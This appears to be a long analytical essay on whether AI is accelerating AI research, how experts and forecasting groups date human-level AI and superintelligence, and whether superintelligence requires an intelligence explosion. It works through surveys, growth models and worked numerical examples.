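In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra measures progress in effective computing, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In her argument, AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, while computing power grows at its usual pace. If algorithms would have contributed half of each year's progress without AI, they have to contribute three times as much to double total yearly progress. If they would have contributed two-thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens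 it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

This step depends on METR being right that growth in training computing did not accelerate. It also assumes that AECI rises steadily as effective computing multiplies. If some of the extra points came from practising on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, the algorithms may have improved less than this step implies.

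Her next step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a tenfold increase in thinking doesn't produce ten times as many discoveries. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which gives

pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment computing)

If the computing power available for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.

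The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour half the weight, and nobody has measured that weight well for AI research. If it were 70 per cent, tripling the pace would require only about 4.8 times as much labour, and if it were 30 per cent, about 39 times as much. With the weight at half, researchers would need half the labour gain if they had twice as much computing for experiments as the old trend would have given them. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in computing for training, which is separate from computing for experiments.

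The table keeps Cotra's square root but varies how much AI has sped up overall progress, and shows how much faster researchers would have to work in each case.

| Overall speed-up from AI | If algorithms give half of progress without AI | If they give two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.67 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

The row for 1.67 corresponds to METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, and it shows researchers speeding up by a factor of about four or five. The rows for 1.3 and 3 use the figures that METR said would not surprise it, and their results differ by a factor of about ten.

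Cotra also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. After several months at that pace, she thinks the required speed-up may have risen from between 4 and 9 to about 10. As an illustration, if the same labour and computing produced discoveries 20 per cent more slowly than they would have without the acceleration, labour would have to be about 1.6 times as great to compensate, and Cotra's range would become roughly 6 to 14. Her figure of 10 is near the middle of this new range, but the range depends on an invented number for the added difficulty.

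Cotra notes that Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about 12, surprisingly close to her own estimate. This adds little support for her estimate, because METR considers those polls weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if someone had timed researchers on comparable projects with and without the models.

She also explains that a tenfold speed-up would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This is better than giving every researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. In her view, AI has already overcome some of the duplicated effort that limits large groups.

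Her last step is that better models should speed up researchers further, which should produce better models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she argues, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The earlier steps weaken the conclusion because they imply that a very large gain in research speed produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. If researchers sped up from 10 times their old pace to 100 times, the formula would raise the pace of discovery from about 3.2 times its old level to 10 times. If algorithms provide half of progress without AI, overall progress would rise from about 2.1 times the old pace to 5.5 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Five years of progress in one would still be extraordinary, but it would require that further tenfold gain in research speed.

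Because new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out, AI's help has to grow just to keep progress at its new pace, and has to grow faster than that to accelerate it again. We can't tell from a tenfold speed-up today how quickly the speed-up is growing. The staff's estimates doubled over a few months, which suggests that it is growing fast, but they come from the same polls that METR discounts. Her estimate of 10 is a reasonable guess about 2026, but predicting superintelligence within a year requires a further assumption that the published evidence doesn't support.

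### What a doubled pace can show

A real speed-up could still fall short of an explosion, according to some economic arguments made before METR's report. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Earlier that year, Cunningham and colleagues warned that AI might cause only a short growth spurt.

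METR's finding is consistent with both arguments. It measures how fast capability is rising, but a self-sustaining loop depends on how much each gain adds to the next. In the growth equation, the pace could double because of a higher value of *k*, the constant that sets the overall pace. Good coding assistants might raise *k* once and then have no further effect. The pace could also double because the returns exponent is above 1, in which case the pace would keep rising.

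Suppose the old pace multiplied capability by about 2.7 each year, the pace has just doubled, and people and computing power stay fixed from now on. The table shows how the pace of progress then compares with the old pace, assuming the index rises by the same amount each time capability multiplies by a given factor.

| Returns exponent | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
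| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

After two and a half years, progress has returned to its old pace if the exponent is 0.8, while capability has become infinite if the exponent is 1.2. All three cases begin with the same doubling, so we can't use it to tell an explosion from a one-off gain.

Another year of measurements would help if they were precise enough. METR's interval runs from about 20 per cent below its estimate to almost 50 per cent above it. With a margin that wide, an observer in late 2027 might not be able to tell whether the pace was rising, falling or constant. Companies also keep adding staff and chips, which could hide diminishing returns for years.

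Anthropic's precautions may complicate the comparison, because slower progress in 2027 could reflect them rather than a weaker loop. Tech Trenches reports that the company has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company also plans not to use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could verify any of these precautions. If each model helps to build the next, the 14-day pause adds two weeks to the generation time. That is a noticeable increase, since Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another.

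## What forecasts say about near and distant dates

The measurements at Anthropic show how fast AI was improving in 2026, but forecasters still have to use their judgement to estimate when superintelligence might arrive. Most of the dates they give are for human-level AI, and many of their forecasts of superintelligence are guesses about how soon it would follow.

### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system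 must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Multiplying their answers together gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
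| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance the experts give AGI doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057, so 2050 is not the date by which they think it more likely than not. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. AI Impacts had invited people who published in six leading venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 replies. The replies are from December 2024, before nearly all the progress of the past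 two years.

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that readers can compare its surveys. The date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

These researchers gave an earlier date for machines that can do every task than the institute's experts gave for a system that only has to do most non-physical ones. The different conditions of the forecasts explain part of the gap. AI Impacts tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the institute's forecasters have to allow for wars, bans and the possibility that the panel won't agree.

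Researchers in a newer poll gave much earlier dates. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of the researchers. But Cybernews's definition of AGI required only that a system do a "wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and some people think current systems already do that.

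### From human level to superintelligence

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 per cent and 50 per cent.

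In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked researchers a stricter version of the question, about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were 10 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60 per cent within thirty. The researchers gave higher median answers, 20 per cent and 80 per cent, when asked whether machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example tenfold, over the same periods.

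AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, just over half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Many researchers evidently take the feedback loop seriously without expecting superintelligence within two years.

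Combining two surveys gives a rough estimate of the chance of superintelligence by a near date and a distant one. The institute's experts gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of following within two years, the chance of it by 2041 is at least 2 per cent. The experts gave about a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2065. If superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of following within thirty years, the chance of it by 2095 is at least 36 per cent. These are minimums because they leave out AGI that arrives later and superintelligence that follows more slowly. The calculation combines answers from different people who used different definitions, and it assumes that the time between AGI and superintelligence doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

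The institute's panel also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale on which electricity counts as a technology of the century and the rise of humans ranks at the top. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching the top level by 2040. The scale doesn't measure AI's ability, but this forecast suggests that few of them expect superintelligence to transform the world within 14 years.

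### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its dates every few months. Besides superintelligence, it forecasts three earlier milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can take over AI research.
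- A *top-expert-dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work.

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for a scenario called AI 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised it as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. Kokotajlo said the group's estimates had been later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

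Gary Marcus treated the change as a defeat for the whole idea. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The new forecast did not justify that much confidence, because Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was then late 2029, which still left a substantial chance that it would arrive a year or more earlier.

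The dates soon moved back:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence by early 2028, in the AI 2027 scenario |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo) or January 2030 (his colleague Eli Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

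The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). thezvi quotes the November forecasts, which followed METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasters called that report their biggest single source. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

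Both large revisions involved an uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In December the group moved its dates later, partly because it expected less speed-up before coding was fully automated. In November METR estimated that AI had already caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Kokotajlo had given progress only about a 4 per cent chance of accelerating as it did.

A simple model from August shows why small changes in this quantity matter so much. It defines the gain as the number of times faster AI makes software engineers, minus 1. It assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals until engineers work 20 times as fast, which is roughly where Kokotajlo placed the automated coder. He estimated that engineers already worked twice as fast and that the gain doubled every five months. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

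The first row of the table uses his estimates. The others use a slower doubling, a lower starting point or both:

| Present speed of engineers | Gain doubles every | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 10 months | March 2030 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.2 times | 10 months | February 2032 |

The lower starting point is the top of the range that METR found in an earlier study, although METR thought that study understated the gain. The first row would lead to a different answer about 2028 than the other three, but all four would lead to the same answer about 2100.

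Revisions like November's therefore matter much more for near dates than for distant ones. In August Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070. New evidence could easily double his figure for 2027, but his figure for 2070 could rise by at most ten points. The remaining 10 per cent depends on things that a year of benchmark scores can't settle, such as whether present methods will stop working and whether anyone will find new ones.

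Distant forecasts can also look unstable when people express them as dates. AI Impacts has asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later. When a probability rises slowly, a small change in it can move the date by decades. For example, if the chance rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, adding 5 points brings the 50% date forward by about 17 years.

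A probability for 2100 can stay steady without being accurate, because little that happens in one year could prove it wrong. Forecasts for near dates can be checked sooner.

The November forecasts may have moved too far. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and they depend heavily on an estimate that METR said could be as low as 1.3 times the old pace. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher has somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default. He also argues that the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been reporting similar progress. However, he sometimes uses "superintelligence" for a system that can automate AI research, a much lower standard than Bostrom's.

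Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He reports that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend predicted. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, and METR's mostly from Anthropic, so they could both be right about the companies they describe. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to everyday research, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will eventually do such work.

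### Not soon, not with language models, or not ever

Newspapers often group together everyone who doubts the short forecasts, but their doubts have very different consequences over a century.

In October 2025, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade away. That would be about 2035, well before the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. By December, Karpathy was describing AI coding agents as a "powerful alien tool" that was transforming programming. His tone about programming had changed, but he could consistently still expect AGI to take a decade.

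Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expresses similar doubt, giving about a 6 per cent chance that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will come true. Such a low probability for one near date provides almost no evidence about 2050.

In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world works, largely from sources such as video, and he is working on systems designed to do that. If he is right, more computing power for today's models won't be enough, and the date depends on when a different approach succeeds. That would make near dates less likely, but in a century researchers could try many approaches.

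Many researchers seem to share LeCun's doubt without expecting a long wait. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent said it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have given both answers.

Only four researchers in that poll, or 3.9 per cent, thought AGI impossible. Landgrebe and Smith defend this view, the only one of the three that keeps the probability low however long people wait. The institute's experts left a 20 per cent chance of no agreed AGI by 2100, but that figure also covers later arrival, disasters and a panel that can't agree.

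### Wording, respondents and past record

The wording of a question can move a forecast by more than half a century. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the gap. Neither date should count as the researchers' settled opinion, since many of them evidently hadn't made their answers consistent.

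Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represented people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it used to find participants. Staff at these companies know more about unreleased models, but they also have money and careers at stake.

Averages also hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and judged that none seemed especially reliable.

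Early predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', as were failed predictions to those whose dates had not yet passed.

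Two current forecasts also fall in that range. The researchers' date of 2042 was 18 years away when they chose it, and the institute's experts chose 2050 when it was 24 years away. But in AI Impacts' surveys, the date has come closer rather than always staying twenty years ahead. In 2016 researchers placed high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and eight years later they placed it 18 years away. If they had simply kept postponing the date as time passed, it would have stayed about 45 years away.

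More recently, forecasters have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

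Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

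That is good evidence against assuming that the most cautious forecasters are the most accurate. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Todd's test covers a short period in which the main trends continued. Forecasters who extended those trends would have done well even without knowing where the trends would end.

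## Whether superintelligence and the Singularity stand or fall together

The forecasters who brought their dates forward in November 2026 did so because AI seemed to be speeding up its own development. If they came to doubt that, they would have to move their near dates back, perhaps by years. Whether they should also lower their forecasts for 2100 depends on how closely superintelligence is tied to runaway progress. Both might happen, either could happen without the other, or neither might happen, and each of these four possibilities has serious defenders.

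### Both: an explosion that ends in superintelligence

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* made a prominent case for an abrupt arrival. Alan Chan wrote it with 21 others, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on one that better software could cause without more chips.

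The mechanism starts with the number of AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that output as one researcher's working day. OpenAI's daily tokens would then equal the work of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ a few thousand. The estimate assumes that AI of expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models.

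This workforce would then build better software, which would enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues use the growth equation in which λ measures how much additional researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging published estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

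A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means twice as many researchers work 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate than either alone, so one can keep the ratio and lower both. If both are halved, making λ 0.7, the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. Software has to become about 130,000 times better to reach it, instead of about 370 times, and may run out of room for improvement before then.

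The ratio is uncertain too. For two of the three research areas, its 90 per cent interval extends below 1, the threshold for acceleration. Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made better software look more important than it was.

Computing power for experiments may be the most serious obstacle. If a method has to be tested at a tenth of the scale of the largest models before anyone can trust it, the tests must grow as the models do. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing needed for the experiments and the final models in the same proportion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion under these conditions. However, researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and nobody knows how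 much further this method can be extended. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Continued growth at that rate would ease the shortage of computing power, but the acceleration would then depend partly on spending.

Chan and colleagues also acknowledge other obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, and some research tasks may resist automation. They judge that the evidence is consistent with an explosion, but that AI does not yet help enough to start one.

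An explosion in their sense could also end below superintelligence. Nobody knows whether a decade of progress in one year would be enough to reach it. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at most things. Much of the gain could come from running more AI researchers, as in Ord's labour explosion, without making any of them more intelligent.

### Superintelligence without a Singularity

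The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that AI will advance gradually to superintelligence. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on the world. AI would therefore transform the economy before superintelligence existed. He thought technology had usually developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

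He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for an abrupt change. A small difference in their brains led to an enormous difference in what they could achieve, so a small improvement in AI might do the same. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every version of their systems useful. This is a good reply as long as developers can measure usefulness, but it is weaker for abilities that appear without anyone aiming for them.

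AI Impacts quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, and the test assumes that a one-year doubling will follow. Christiano wrote in the same essay that he thought an intelligence explosion very likely, but he denied that it would come without warning.

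In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come at a later date. Both can be right, because the impact could come further ahead of superintelligence and still be many years away.

World output may also be a poor measure of how abruptly AI improves. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might become superintelligent before it has much effect on output. A reply to the essay gives a simple model in which people's output stays constant while AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, the total has risen by 98 per cent, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires. If AI's output quadruples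 every year instead, the total has risen by only 50 per cent. Smooth growth in AI can therefore count as slow or fast, depending on its rate. A report for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

Superintelligence could also arrive gradually without any single superintelligent machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services that would each do a limited job, such as translation, engineering design or, most importantly, developing new services. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has, but only to translate. Because the collection could produce a new service whenever someone needed one, it would eventually cover almost every task.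 It would then be superintelligent by a definition that compares performance task by task, though no part of it would have to pursue goals of its own.

In Drexler's account, AI could improve AI without any machine rewriting itself. Developers already automate AI research one part at a time, and if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the remaining parts too. The improvement would then take place across an industry, with stable systems building other stable systems. A self-rewriting agent would be harder to build and, he argues, would offer nothing that these systems could not.

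Companies have not followed this plan closely. Since 2019 they have built general models that each perform thousands of tasks, and by 2026 they were selling agents that act for long periods with little supervision. Customers want to delegate a whole project rather than assemble it from services. Drexler's argument shows that superintelligence doesn't require a single self-improving agent, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody will build one.

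It is also not an argument against an explosion, since Drexler calls the automation of AI research "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion". So neither he nor Christiano defends superintelligence without runaway progress. The case for that comes from arguments such as Noah Smith's, in which AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, or from a growth equation with a returns exponent below 1. But AI that could do everything would also do AI research, so someone who expects steady progress all the way to superintelligence has to explain why this enormous new workforce would only offset the growing difficulty of the problems. That could happen, as it did with human researchers in the chip industry, but it isn't a safe assumption.

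### A Singularity without superintelligence

Economic growth could accelerate far beyond today's rates even if no machine were more intelligent than a person. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described an economy in which brain emulations do the work. Once a company can copy a skilled worker as cheaply as it can make a computer, the supply of labour grows as quickly as factories can produce hardware. Hanson expected such an economy to double every month or so.

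He based this partly on history. By his estimates, output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and the figures for foragers are guesswork, so the argument from copyable labour is stronger.

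Growth models support that argument. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines can do every task involved in producing goods. In the simplest version, output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the level of technology. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

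growth rate of *K* = *sA* − δ

In today's economy, additional machines help less and less because there aren't enough workers to run them. In this model the machines are the workers, so each new one is as useful as the last. Suppose that people reinvest a quarter of output, that a year's output is initially worth a third of the value of the machines, and that 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. If technology improves by only 2 per cent a year, output grows by about 5 per cent in the first year, 19 per cent a year after fifty years and 57 per cent a year after a century. Growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. It can become infinite at a finite date if machines also do the research and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. The model doesn't require machines to do any task better than a person can.

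Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments of this kind in 2023. They asked whether AI that could replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They found such explosive growth plausible but didn't think high confidence in it was justified. The weak links that Jones emphasises are one reason for caution.

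Hanson's own example is not a clear case of a Singularity without superintelligence. He expected a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, which would make it a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. An economy of billions of emulations might also qualify as a collective superintelligence. Hanson thought the era of emulations might last only a year or two, which the emulations would experience as a thousand years or more. In that time, they could well build a mind that surpassed their own.

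A cleaner example would be machines that worked at ordinary human speed and were no more intelligent than the people they replaced, but were cheap enough to outnumber them. This is possible in theory, but it is hard to believe it would last, because such an economy would have a vast number of researchers and a strong incentive to improve its workers. Explosive growth without superintelligence therefore seems more likely to be a stage on the way to superintelligence than a permanent condition.

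### Neither: AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

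When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", they do not mean that its effects will be small. They later explained that AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors. One was that sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. Their position is therefore partly a forecast that such AI will not come soon.

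Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that hospitals and schools will change suddenly, but it gives little reason to doubt the self-improvement loop, because AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone else and need no one's permission to reorganise their laboratories. A laboratory might build a superintelligence while the rest of the economy still looked normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument to rule that out. They think that in most real work, unlike chess, human limitations leave AI little room to far outperform people, especially people who use AI tools themselves. That may be true of forecasting elections, but it is less convincing for mathematics, engineering and research, where nothing suggests that present human performance is close to the best possible.

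### What each sense of "Singularity" requires

Whether superintelligence and the Singularity go together also depends on which of the four senses someone has in mind. The middle column shows whether superintelligence is necessary, and the last column shows whether it is sufficient.

| Sense | Could it happen without superintelligence? | Would superintelligence bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes. Human-level AI could start one, and it could stall early | Only if someone used it for AI research and returns stayed high |
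| Limit to prediction | Not for Vinge, but very fast change might have the same effect | Probably, unless people could confine it to narrow, checkable tasks |
| Accelerating change | Yes. Technology has accelerated before | Not necessarily, because the remaining problems might be harder |
| Finite-time singularity | Yes, as a curve for money or software, though nothing real becomes infinite | No |

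Superintelligence and the Singularity are most closely connected when the Singularity means a limit to prediction, since Vinge defined the event by the arrival of greater-than-human minds. Even then, the connection isn't complete. Hanson wrote a book predicting life after the arrival of emulations, including their wages and cities, so he evidently did not think forecasting would break down.

### Two mistaken inferences

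Superintelligence may be possible even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Some people conclude otherwise, but their conclusion follows only if an explosion is the only way to get there. Thorstad's arguments against an explosion, for instance, leave open the possibility of gradual progress. It is also a mistake to conclude that there will be an explosion because superintelligence is possible. That some physical system could have the ability doesn't imply that people or machines will find such a system quickly. Engineers might build the first superintelligence in 2150 and need another fifty years to improve on it.

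Some invented figures show how much each mistake matters over different horizons:

| | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of superintelligence if there is an explosion | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of superintelligence if there is not | 2% | 60% |
| Overall chance of superintelligence | 11% | 66% |
| Share of that chance that involves an explosion | 83% | 27% |

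If someone with these beliefs became certain that no explosion would happen, her ten-year forecast for superintelligence would fall from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, but her forecast for the century would fall only from 66 per cent to 60 per cent. The ten-year forecast depends mostly on an explosion because steady progress has so little time to produce superintelligence. Over a century, steady progress has much more time, so ruling out an explosion makes little difference.

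### From software to factories

Even if software improved explosively, the physical world might change much more slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish an intelligence explosion from a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. A laboratory can copy a better program in minutes, but a new material needs experiments, suppliers and factories, and often a regulator's approval. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even AI that surpassed people in general ability might not speed up technology very much.

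Suppose a new medicine takes three years of design and analysis, then seven years of trials and manufacturing. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, each medicine would still take seven years. Companies could test many more medicines at once, so more might arrive after those seven years. Better simulations could shorten some trials, and robots could build factories faster, although someone would have to build the robots first.

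This delay gives society more time to adapt to some changes, but not to every danger. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. In computer security, software could deliver both attacks and defences quickly, though organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

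### How much time people would have to respond

| Case | Likely warning |
|---|---|
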